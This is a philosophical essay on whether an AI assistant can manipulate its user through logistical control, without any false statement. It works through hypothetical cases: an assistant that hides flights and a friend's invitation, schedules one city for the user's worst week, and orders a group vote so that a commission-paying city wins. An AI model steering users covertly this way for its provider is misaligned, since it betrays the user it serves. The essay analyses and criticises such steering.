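# Manipulation by arranging a person's surroundings: can an AI assistant steer someone without deceiving them?

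## How an assistant can steer a person without saying anything false

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries out multi-step tasks for its user, such as finding a flight, paying for it, adding it to a calendar and telling the hotel. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define such systems as agents that "plan and execute sequences of actions on behalf of a user", in line with what the user expects. They foresee people turning to assistants even for making long-term plans and choosing life goals.

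An AI assistant can influence its user through what it writes, and also through which flights it lists, which messages it passes on and which week it leaves free. Discussion of manipulation by AI often starts from the writing. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, opens its summary of "influence and manipulation" with the effects of AI-generated content. Arranging a person's surroundings raises the separate question of whether an assistant can manipulate her when every sentence it writes to her is true and, if it can, what is wrong with that.

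### Ana's month

Suppose Ana has two job offers, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and a month to answer. She asks her assistant to plan the month so that she can visit both cities and decide. The assistant can read her mail and calendar, book travel with her card and write to her friends. The company that runs the assistant gains if she picks Lisbon, because a relocation firm there pays it a fee for each newcomer. Nobody has told Ana about the fee. The month can go in three ways, and in all of them everything the assistant writes to her is true.

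In the *open refusal*, Ana asks for flights to Oslo and the assistant replies that it will not book trips there. She is annoyed, but she knows the assistant won't help and can still buy a flight from the airline in twenty minutes. Oslo now takes more effort to book than Lisbon, which may affect her choice in a busy month, though she can see the obstacle and get around it.

In the *silent omission*, the assistant sends Ana a travel plan with several flights to Lisbon and none to Oslo. It also sorts her mail, and when a friend who works in Oslo writes to propose dinner, it leaves the dinner out of her morning digest and off her calendar without telling her. Each flight in the plan is real and each price is correct. But someone who asks for her travel options and receives a list will usually assume it is more or less complete, so many people would say that the assistant has deceived her, although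 nothing on the list is false. There is less time to correct the omission of the dinner, because it has a fixed date, while the Oslo flights stay on sale for anyone who looks.

In the *arranged month*, the calendar is complete and includes both trips. But the assistant schedules Oslo for the worst week of the month, when Ana's current employer closes its quarterly accounts, and she arrives at dawn on a night flight with an office visit at nine. She sees Lisbon over a long weekend, rested and with her closest friends, whom the assistant invited. If she asks why Oslo is in that week, the assistant can truthfully answer that the fare was lowest then. She could move the trip with one message, but she probably won't, because people do take night flights and travel in bad weeks, and no single entry seems worth complaining about.

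The example leaves open how the plan came about. Someone at the provider may have written a rule that favours Lisbon. Or the assistant's training may have rewarded plans that ended in a fee, without anyone deciding anything about Ana.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion, which philosophers usually call rational persuasion, means giving a person reasons and letting her weigh them. A colleague who has lived in both cities and sets out their rents and salaries for Ana is persuading her. Coercion means forcing someone to comply, or threatening her with something so bad that she has no real choice, as when a landlord tells a tenant to drop her complaint or lose the flat. Manipulation is influence on a person's conduct that is neither persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. A father who doesn't want his daughter to move abroad and sighs at every meal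 about how lonely he will be is manipulating her, as most people use the word.

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that most theories treat it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure, while a minority of philosophers doubt that any one definition will fit. It also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. These questions are easy to confuse. Anyone who counts every influence besides persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody, which few people would accept.

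In all three versions of Ana's month, the assistant neither threatens her nor offers her a reason to prefer Lisbon, so all three fall in the disputed territory. They also differ from the standard examples of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, among them charm, guilt, exaggeration, nagging and making her doubt her own judgment, and the assistant uses none of the ten on Ana. Nearly all of them work on what Tonya believes or feels, though threatening to sulk also changes the consequences of her choice.

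*Psychological manipulation* gets someone to act as one wants by working directly on her beliefs, desires, emotions or attention. *Situational manipulation*, sometimes called environmental manipulation, does this by arranging her options or circumstances. A large part of the dispute is about whether situational manipulation counts as manipulation at all.

The study of consumer and public policy offers more neutral terms. *Choice architecture* is how someone selects, orders, times and presents another person's options. A standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call such a change a *nudge* if it aims to alter behaviour without removing options or much changing their costs. *Sludge* is effort or delay that someone adds to an option to discourage people from taking it. The open refusal is close to sludge, since Oslo remains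 possible but takes more effort.

An assistant is in a stronger position to steer someone than the cafeteria manager, who sets out one counter for everybody and whose customers can eat elsewhere. It is more like a private secretary who decides which callers reach a director and at what time of day. The secretary arranges one person's days for years and knows her habits. *Logistical control* is an assistant's similar power over which options, places, times and people its user meets. An assistant can use this power entirely in the user's service, as a good secretary does.

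### Options, places and times, people

Logistical control works through three levers, and they affect a decision in different ways.

Through the lever on options, the assistant controls which alternatives reach Ana. Her *option set* is the alternatives she can actually take, which may differ from the ones she sees. The open refusal and the silent omission both leave most of her option set intact, since she can still fly to Oslo. But the more she relies on the assistant, the less this protects her, because if she never looks anywhere else, a flight it doesn't show her is effectively unavailable.

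An assistant that arranges places and times decides where Ana is, when, and in what condition. It can change the evidence she collects without changing her options. After the arranged month, she will accurately remember feeling flat and irritable in Oslo. But one Tuesday when she was exhausted is a poor sample of life in a city, and she is comparing it with a long weekend among friends.

With the lever on people, the assistant decides whom Ana meets and hears from. This lever is the hardest to fit to the definitions. Suppose her friends tell her over dinner in Lisbon that the city would suit her, and they mean it and give good reasons. This is ordinary rational persuasion by people who have no stake in the fee. The assistant only chose who came to dinner. Had it chosen the friend from Oslo instead, Ana would have heard good reasons on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy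 raises a similar worry about accurate information, noting that even a nudge that only informs might be manipulative in its selection of what to tell.

### What assistants could arrange by late 2026

Much of what Ana's assistant does was available, paid or free, by the end of 2026. In November, Google made the Tasks feature of its Gemini assistant free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). The feature can call businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, had used it when a warning light came on in his minivan, and Gemini phoned two nearby dealerships and found a time that suited his calendar. The assistant can draw on a user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, according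 to the summary in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

Google lets users set a spending cap, and Gemini stops for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". These limits are sensible protections against unwanted spending by an assistant. They would do little for Ana in the arranged month, because she would look at each ticket, find nothing wrong with it and approve it.

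Assistants also handle travel and messages. Sood (2026) reported in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* that AI Mode, a conversational form of Google's search engine, tracks flight prices in more than 180 countries and books hotels in the United States. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Espósito (2026) described in *5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks* how Gemini can monitor a user's inbox and calendar and compile scheduled news digests. Consumer products can therefore already influence a user's options, and where and when the user does things. Their ability to influence which people the user deals with is less developed. The calls that Woodward described went to car dealerships, and choosing which friends join a trip would be a further step, but an assistant that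 monitors an inbox could readily affect whose messages its user notices.

Assistants also can't do some things their users might expect. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United has barred AI agents from booking its flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible conflict with federal rules. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site. A flight can be missing from an assistant's list because the airline wants it left out, so a gap in Ana's travel plan would not by itself show that her provider was steering her.

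Advertising gives real providers a motive like her provider's. Google brought ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), whose own experiments concern chatbots that recommend a sponsor's more expensive flight. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, among adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, the ad business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and had spread to more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That announcement, addressed largely to advertisers, describes people who come to ChatGPT with a decision to make, including people "looking for a job".

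Google has moved in the same direction. In October it extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). It now plans to show ads in the Gemini app and to use conversational data to detect commercial intent, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026). Gemini is the assistant that telephones dealerships and reads calendars, so the same product would then be able to arrange a person's surroundings and earn money from advertisers.

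None of this is evidence that either company arranges anyone's month for an advertiser's benefit. OpenAI promises to label every ad, keep ads visually separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers, though it does match ads to the topic of the conversation and, depending on settings, to past chats. The promise is substantial for a product that mostly answers questions, but it is less suited to an assistant that takes actions. In the arranged month, the fee could determine the week in which Ana saw Oslo without changing a sentence of any answer she received. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether a calendar entry counts as an "answer", and calendars have no customary place for a "sponsored" label.

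### Four positions

People disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with this kind of influence. Some hold that manipulation acts on the mind, so someone who changes only Ana's options or circumstances does not manipulate her, though they may wrong her in another way. Others hold that arranging a person's situation to get her to act as one wants can be manipulation even if she sees her options clearly. Defenders of choice architecture point out that any plan for the month has to put Oslo somewhere, and conclude that arranging choices is unavoidable and often acceptable. Still others focus less on the word "manipulation" and more on how much power the provider has over Ana, and whose interests the assistant serves when hers and the provider's differ.

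## The view that manipulation acts on the mind, not on options

A landlord who wants a tenant to leave can cut off her heating or tell her falsely that the council is about to condemn the building. Cutting the heating makes the flat worse and gives her a sound reason to leave, while the lie makes her misjudge a flat that is as good as ever. Some philosophers would call only the lie manipulation. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew this distinction in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

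Claudia Mills distinguishes two ways to get a person to act. One can change the facts they face, such as prices, penalties or the flights on sale, or change how they see and weigh those facts. Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for certain morally troubling changes of the second kind, though she grants that other writers use it for both. On her account, a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones.

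This is partly a choice about how to use a word, but there are good grounds for choosing as Raz and Mills do. When a bus company cancels its last night service, passengers start leaving parties at eleven. The company has changed what they do, and may have treated them badly, but it hasn't tampered with their judgment. If this were manipulation, many prices, timetables and opening hours would be too. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle observes that changing someone's situation can make it rational for her to do what the person changing it wants. He tentatively compares such a change to a trap, which closes options that used to be open, and psychological manipulation to a trick, which gets her to pick one option while all the others remain available.

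The person also loses something different in each case. On Noggle's account, closing an option limits her autonomy because she can no longer carry out a choice she might have made, while psychological manipulation damages her autonomy earlier, as she makes up her mind. A person who meets a locked door can still use her judgment to look for another door or to complain, but if someone has damaged her judgment, she has to rely on that same judgment to notice the damage.

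The encyclopedia reports a related point from Sarah Buss, that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's ability to choose and usually depends on her using it. This fits Raz's contrast, since removing an option takes away at least one choice. Buss argues that, because the target still chooses, the duty not to manipulate or deceive has little to do with autonomy, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Others who accept Raz's contrast may not want that conclusion. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, disagree with her about deception, and the encyclopedia gives a reply on behalf of the autonomy view, that a person with false information is less able to reach the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. Buss's point can't by itself distinguish the three versions of Ana's month, because Ana chooses between Lisbon and Oslo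 herself in all of them.

### What it means to act on the mind

Raz's word "perverts" needs an explanation, and the most influential one comes from Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*. He pictures a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. She might indeed lose her job, but that has no bearing on the holidays. Jack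 brings it up to make her too anxious to resist him.

In his account of manipulation, Noggle deliberately left out cases in which one person manoeuvres another into having few options. He compared such manoeuvring to herding cattle, and manipulation to riding a horse.

The ideal settings are those that the influencer believes in, even if he is wrong. Noggle chose this standard for two reasons. It keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false. It also means that a person can tell when she is manipulating someone, and a rule against manipulation would be of little use if she could not. The drawback is that sincere people can never manipulate, however warped their ideals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve Egon. On Noggle's definition,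 Egon could lie to people, frighten them and play on their feelings without manipulating them.

In 2025 Noggle published a book on a broader theory, the Mistake Account, which its publisher summarizes as the claim that all ordinary manipulation is "mistake-inducing" (Noggle, in *Manipulation*). The mistake can be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgment. Noggle added *akrasia* to explain manipulative pressure, such as nagging. A father who buys his son a new phone after a week of nagging has no false beliefs about phones, but he has done what he thinks he shouldn't. According to the encyclopedia, it remains to be seen whether this will convince people. An obvious difficulty is that the father might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who doubts that manipulation has a strict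 definition, set out their rival views in the same journal in 2026. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, promise replies from four more authors in March 2027.

Anne Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 account but narrows it. Her 2014 definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, requires that the manipulator *directly* influence someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, and that the person fall short of the ideals for them in a way that typically goes against her interests or is likely to do so in the circumstances. An early workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, shows why she added these conditions. A father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel a trip has worsened her judgment, but Barnhill thinks that drugging someone is not manipulating her, and she uses "directly" to exclude such cases.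 The condition about interests excludes the case of an adviser who tells a president that a war will help him win re-election. The president may become more selfish than he should be, but Barnhill regards this as advice because the adviser has appealed to his interests.

In work from 2025 that the encyclopedia summarises, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's effort to respond to her reasons for action, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator doesn't bypass her reasoning, because his plan relies on her thinking her way to the result he wants.

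### The open refusal

Most of these accounts require an intention, so suppose a product manager at Ana's provider wrote the rule that favours Lisbon to collect the fee. When the assistant refuses to book Oslo, Ana rightly believes the trip now takes more effort, and her annoyance is fair. In Mills's terms, the rule has changed the outer side of her choice. It has moved none of Noggle's three levers away from its ideal setting, so it also falls outside Barnhill's definition. On Renzo's account, the twenty minutes it takes Ana to book a flight herself are a small but real reason against Oslo, and nothing prevents her from giving that reason the small weight it deserves. The refusal is interference with her options, or at most mild pressure.

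Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. But that pressure works through the patient's feelings about his doctor, and Ana wouldn't disappoint anyone by going to the airline's website.

Under the Mistake Account, the refusal can still be manipulation in one case. Ana might believe that she ought to see Oslo, put off the booking every evening because it is a chore, and give up when the fares have doubled. She has acted against her own judgment, and if the product manager was counting on that, the refusal was manipulation by akrasia. If she had judged that Oslo wasn't worth the trouble, the refusal would have been only an obstacle. This result seems reasonable for sludge in general, which often works because people put off small chores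 they intend to do.

Ana also doesn't know why the assistant refuses. She may assume that the airline has blocked it, as United has blocked AI agents. Radim Bělohrad, whom Noggle quotes in his survey of political manipulation, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. If the assistant gave a false reason for refusing, it would be deceiving her about the provider's motives, and everyone who thinks manipulation acts on the mind could object to that. The same objection doesn't apply if the assistant refuses without giving a reason, although that is poor service from an assistant she relies on to book both trips. As Noggle stressed in 1996, influence that is not manipulative can still be wrong on other grounds.

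### Does a list imply that it is complete?

The silent omission fits the view because it changed what Ana knows, which is part of her mind, and left her options intact. It can seem a harder case at first because the assistant appears only to have changed which options reach her. Keith Dowding, whom Noggle quotes, wrote in 2011 that restricting a person's information was the most discussed form of manipulation in the literature.

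However, withholding information is not always deception. A shop assistant who doesn't mention a cheaper shop down the road hasn't deceived anyone. To show that Ana's assistant did deceive her, we need an argument that the list of flights implied something false even though every line on it was true.

1. Ana said that she wanted to visit both cities, and asked for a travel plan.
2. When someone asks for options and gets a list, she may normally take it that the list leaves out nothing she would obviously want to see. If a waiter recites three desserts, a diner concludes that there are three, or at least that the kitchen has no others to offer her tonight.
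3. By sending a list with no flights to Oslo, the assistant therefore conveyed that it had found no suitable ones.
4. This was false, because it had found several.
5. The product manager who wrote the rule knew that it would leave users with this impression, and wanted it to.
6. Intentionally giving someone a false impression is deceiving her, whether or not one utters a false sentence.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. People often convey something without stating it, which philosophers of language call an *implicature*. Someone who says he ate some of the biscuits, for example, conveys that he left a few. Noggle cites a stronger idea from Charles Fried, that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises to assert only what he believes. The assistant kept that promise with every flight it listed, so the argument needs a further commitment about what a list leaves out.

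The natural reply is that no one expects a complete list. Search engines show ten results out of millions, and an assistant that returned every possible flight to Lisbon would be useless. An experienced user knows the list is partial and concludes nothing from an option's absence, so she has no false belief and nobody has deceived her.

The reply defeats any argument that assumes the list is literally complete, but the second step assumes less. A person who asks for a selection expects some options to be left out, but she also expects the selection to serve her request. If the assistant shows Ana five of forty flights to Lisbon because they are cheap and leave at sensible hours, it has not misled her. If it drops one of the two cities she named because the other one pays, the selection does not serve her request. The reply is stronger when the request is vague. If Ana had asked for "somewhere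 warm in March", a list without Seville would imply very little about Seville. The reply is also strong when the list has a clear heading, such as "Flights to Lisbon only" or "Offers from our partners", because the heading cancels the implicature. A provider that wanted to avoid deceiving its users could therefore do so easily by adding one.

A second difficulty is that Ana is unlikely to conclude that there are no flights to Oslo. She would probably think that the assistant had made an error, and ask. The argument works better for the dinner, since the morning digest does not look incomplete without it. If Ana asked herself whether anyone in Oslo had written, she would say no, because the digest exists to tell her about such messages. One could object that she is ignorant of the invitation but has no false belief about it. On Noggle's 1996 account, this makes little difference. He states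 that intentionally omitting relevant information counts as manipulation, and his examples include charities that collect for a good cause and fail to mention how much of the money goes on salaries.

The view can therefore condemn the silent omission, though its holders may not all call it manipulation. Barnhill's workshop draft excludes plain lying from manipulation, so by her account an assistant that wrote "there are no flights to Oslo" would have lied to Ana without manipulating her. It would be odd if just leaving the flights out made it a manipulator. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, discusses a man at a fork in the road who sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk. The provider's fee for each newcomer to Lisbon is much the same arrangement. Todd thinks the man deceives the drivers but doesn't manipulate them, and suspects the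 reason is that the trick requires no special knowledge of their situation or psychology. Leaving out the Oslo flights requires no such knowledge either, because it would work on anybody. Suppressing the dinner took more knowledge, since the assistant had to pick out the one message likely to make Oslo attractive to Ana.

### The arranged month

In the arranged month both trips are on the calendar, so nothing has been left out. Ana may still believe that the assistant chose the dates purely for her benefit, and a defender of the view could say that the calendar gives her this false belief, just as the list gave her one about the flights. But suppose the provider had told her plainly about the fee, and she hadn't minded and had let the assistant carry on. She would then believe nothing false about the flights, the dates or the provider's motives, yet the two visits would still go as the assistant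 had arranged them.

These accounts recognise other faults besides false belief. If Ana is exhausted and the streets of Oslo look bleak to her, she may take the bleakness for a fact about the city. On Noggle's 1996 account, her emotions are then drawing her attention to the wrong things, much as Jill's did when Jack mentioned the layoffs. True information can have a similar effect. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a doctor who wants an elderly patient to turn down a treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and this frightens her into refusing a treatment she had been demanding. If the product manager meant Ana's tiredness to affect her view of Oslo, Noggle can say that arranging her month this way was manipulation, even though the assistant changed only her calendar.

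That verdict depends on what the product manager believed. Suppose he sincerely thinks that first impressions are a sound guide to a city and that people choose best when they follow them. Then he hasn't tried to move any of Ana's levers away from what he regards as ideal, so he hasn't manipulated her on the 1996 definition. Noggle accepts this result for sincere advertisers, adding "if any such there be". The Mistake Account also fails to count this as manipulation if Ana makes no mistake.

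Barnhill's definition gives a stranger result, since it would split the month in half, with manipulation in Lisbon and something else in Oslo. One of her examples of manipulation is a seller who bakes cookies before an open house, because buyers who smell them are more likely to make an offer. The seller has changed only the surroundings, but the smell of baking is a poor reason to buy a house. Lisbon's long weekend resembles the cookies. The night flight to Oslo is more like the ecstasy, since it alters Ana's mood through her body, and Barnhill excludes drugging as too indirect. She admits that "directly" is imprecise and invites suggestions for sharpening it. She also sets aside manipulation that changes a situation so that the desired response becomes the ideal one, treating it as a separate kind for which she has no account.

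Renzo's account seems to fit the arranged month best. Ana is travelling to find out which job she has more reason to take, and the product manager interferes with that effort while relying on her to reason from what she finds. But whether she *falls short* depends on what her reasons are. The month has led her away from the facts about life in the two cities, so she falls short if those facts are her reasons. If her reasons are instead the considerations available to her at the end of the month, she may respond to them perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for all accounts that define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons.

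Choosing the broader reading would also weaken the distinction Raz and Mills began with. The product manager has influenced Ana's mind only through things outside it: a week, a flight and a guest list. Shakespeare's Iago does something similar when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous, and the encyclopedia uses the scene to question Mills's division between outer and inner changes. A defender can answer that what matters is the effect on the mind, and Othello ends up with a false belief. Ana needn't end up with any comparable fault. Suppose she knows she was tired and allows for it. She still has one dull office meeting in Oslo to compare with three days of good conversation in Lisbon, where she does have close friends. She knows more about Lisbon and prefers not to risk a city she has hardly seen, so she takes the Lisbon job. Given what she knows, this is a sensible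 decision.

On Gorin's view, she may still have been manipulated. He argues that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons or sound arguments. In his example, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who has long believed that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping that they will lead him to take his own life, and they do. Jacques reasons carefully throughout. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires something to go wrong in the target's mind must either find a fault in Jacques's reasoning or say that James did something monstrous but did not manipulate him.

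They can say the same, on a smaller scale, about the provider and the careful Ana. This answer is consistent, but it awkwardly puts the arranged month in the same class as the open refusal, which needed no knowledge of Ana. Todd suspected that manipulation requires special knowledge of the target, and the arranged month uses more of it than the other two versions: when Ana's employer closes its accounts, how she copes with night flights, and which friends she loves best.

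## The view that arranging the situation can itself be manipulation

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow published a story about a man named Smith who wants a bed for the night. Smith goes to a psychiatric clinic, says he has had another terrible fight with his wife, and warns that he will end up drunk and brawling unless the clinic takes him in. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith answers that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who say they have talked him down from the tower. They suggest that the clinic keep him overnight for observation, and the officer admits him.

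Rudinow, whom Noggle quotes in his survey of political manipulation, thought it obvious that Smith had manipulated the officer as well as the policemen. Smith fooled the policemen into thinking he might kill himself, but he had told the officer his plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case with a sharper contrast. A psychiatrist sees through the man's performance, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him once a police officer asks. Even though her beliefs are true and she applies the rules correctly, she does what she didn't want to do, because the man has changed the facts she has to respond to.

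Many people would say that Smith manipulated the psychiatrist too, probably in part because his plan depended on her doing her job properly. A careless psychiatrist might have ignored the rules and sent him home. The admitting officer could also weigh the reason Smith offered and say no, but the police request gave the psychiatrist nothing to weigh.

People who hold that manipulation acts on the mind can deny that he manipulated her. In a 1996 comment on Rudinow's paper, Noggle compared manoeuvring people to herding cattle and suggested "maneuvering" or "railroading" as better words for what the paper described. By 2021 he was more willing to follow ordinary speech. He wrote that "manipulation" seems apt for what Smith does to the officer as well as to the policemen, though he left open whether these are one phenomenon or two that share a name.

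The story is flawed evidence because Smith deceives the policemen, and that deception may account for some of our disapproval of how he treats the officer. Barnhill gives an example without this problem. Your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. During the discussion, your partner asks the children who wants to go on a camping trip, and they cheer. You agree to go rather than disappoint them. Nobody has lied, you saw exactly what your partner did, and now that the children are excited, going may well be the right decision. Barnhill still classes this as manipulation, and it is hard to disagree, because your partner stopped trying to convince you and instead made it harder to say no.

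### From environmental manipulation to heresthetic

The idea is older than Rudinow's story. In 1973 the sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman distinguished "environmental" from "psychic" manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their work influenced Faden, Beauchamp and King, whose 1986 book on informed consent has a similar division. One type of manipulation in that book is the manipulation of options, which Barnhill summarises as adding or removing options in a person's environment, offering rewards, or threatening punishments. Medical ethicists have reason to want this category, because a patient can fully understand an operation and agree to it, and we may still doubt her consent if the surgeon quietly made sure that no other treatment was on offer.

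But the category is very broad. It covers a shop that offers a reward by cutting its prices, and a city that threatens a punishment by fining drivers who park on the pavement. It would also cover the open refusal, since the provider has removed one way of booking Oslo. The encyclopedia quotes a narrower description from Barnhill in 2014, of manipulation that changes a person's options or situation "and thereby changes her attitudes". This fits the arranged month closely, because the assistant changes how Ana feels about living in Oslo by changing when and how she sees it. It fits the open refusal only if being unable to book through the assistant makes Ana less keen on the city.

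In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker called the art of "structuring the world so you can win" *heresthetic*. His examples include dividing opponents, redrawing electoral districts and choosing the order in which a meeting votes. Noggle points out that such tactics work in different ways. A wrecking amendment changes how a bill's supporters vote by making the bill so unappealing that they have good reason to reject it. Redrawing a district can change which party wins even if everyone votes as before.

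### Three friends and a weekend away

In one of Riker's cases, the chairman of an aviation club arranged the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his own preference would win. An assistant could do the same with a vote among friends. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara want to spend a weekend in Athens, Bergen or Cork. Ana ranks the cities in that order. Ben prefers Bergen, then Cork, then Athens. Clara prefers Cork, then Athens, then Bergen. Ana's assistant offers to settle the choice with two votes, the first between two of the cities and the second between the winner and the third city.

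Ana and Clara prefer Athens to Bergen, Ana and Ben prefer Bergen to Cork, and Ben and Clara prefer Cork to Athens. So each city beats one of the others two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The result depends entirely on where the assistant starts.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen against Cork | Bergen | Bergen against Athens | Athens |
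| Athens against Cork | Cork | Cork against Bergen | Bergen |
| Athens against Bergen | Athens | Athens against Cork | Cork |

The city left out of the first vote always wins, because that vote eliminates the only city that could have beaten it. If the provider earns a commission on hotels in Cork, the assistant can make Cork win by holding the vote between Athens and Bergen first. The friends vote honestly, on accurate information, and none of them changes their mind.

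Thinking ahead would not protect the friends. Suppose they know one another's rankings and the assistant opens with Bergen against Cork. Ben sees that a win for Bergen would lead to Athens, his last choice, so he votes for Cork, which then beats Athens. But an assistant that expects the friends to think ahead can still get any of the three cities by choosing which two to put to the first vote. Bergen against Cork leads to Cork, Athens against Cork leads to Athens, and Athens against Bergen leads to Bergen.

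Riker saw nothing wrong in what the chairman did. When a group's preferences run in a circle, there is no single answer to what the group wants, and the chairman could not have found a neutral order for the votes. Riker asked whether it was not "an odd standard to require a man to act against himself". Noggle replies, in discussing electoral districts, that the lack of one correct way to draw the boundaries does not make every way equally legitimate. He also suggests that such tactics might be wrong because people usually regard setting an agenda as an administrative chore, so someone who uses it to decide the outcome takes a power that nobody meant to hand over. This fits the weekend trip well. The chairman was at least a member of the club with his own preference to defend, whereas the friends asked the assistant to run the vote and gave it no vote of its own.

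### The first good offer

An arrangement can also steer one person choosing alone. Suppose Ana needs a hotel in Oslo. She is busy, so she books the first one she sees that is worth at least 7 out of 10 to her. The assistant has found two, one worth 8 to her and one worth 10. She will book whichever it shows her first, so if it starts with the 8, she never sees the 10. The descriptions and prices are accurate in either order.

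Her rule is sensible. Economists call it *satisficing*, taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. It also limits how much she can lose from the way the assistant orders the list. She won't accept anything worth less than 7, so if the best hotel in the city is a 10, she loses at most three points. She could protect herself further by holding out for a 9. But she doesn't know that a 10 exists, and in a city where the best hotel is an 8, she would read the whole list without finding one she'd accept.

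If putting the 8 first is manipulation, we might expect to find a fault in Ana's thinking. Noggle argues that there is one in a similar case, a cafeteria with the healthy food at eye level. He says the customers fall short of an ideal of rationality because they respond to a feature of the food that doesn't matter. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds this unconvincing because people have limited attention, and someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him is not thinking badly. Cohen seems right. If he is, Ana isn't thinking badly either, so the hotel list can be manipulative only because of what the assistant did.

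Another of Cohen's examples depends on timing. A beggar has learned to follow people until they are most likely to give. He follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and approaches the father. The father often gives to charity, though usually to organisations, and he would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. In the shop, his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates make the beggar's need look more urgent. He gives, and doing so is in keeping with his values, but Cohen thinks the beggar has still manipulated him. The beggar waited for the right moment, much as Lisbon is placed on the right weekend in the arranged month, without changing the father's options or telling him anything false.

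The same situations could have arisen by luck. Another beggar might have wandered into the shop at that moment without any plan, and the father would have given him the same coins. A shuffled list would have put the 8 first half the time. The order and the moment can't be manipulative in themselves, so what makes these cases manipulation must be the purpose behind them, or the fact that the target can't see that purpose.

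### Hidden influence

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing a person in a way that she isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The political theorist Alan Ware had proposed something similar in 1981, when he wrote that the manipulator restricts or "structures" the alternatives of another person, who does not know or understand how this affects her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes Alan Strudler, who wrote in 2005 that it is enough for manipulation if a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

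Strudler's wording suggests testing whether the influence would still work if someone explained it to Ana. If she learned that the assistant had put the 8 first for a commission, she would scroll down. If she learned why Oslo fell in the worst week of the month, she would probably move the trip. But she knows about the open refusal from the start and still loses twenty minutes to it. A definition based on hiddenness can therefore distinguish the arranged month from the open refusal without finding fault in Ana's reasoning. The view that manipulation acts on the mind struggled to do this.

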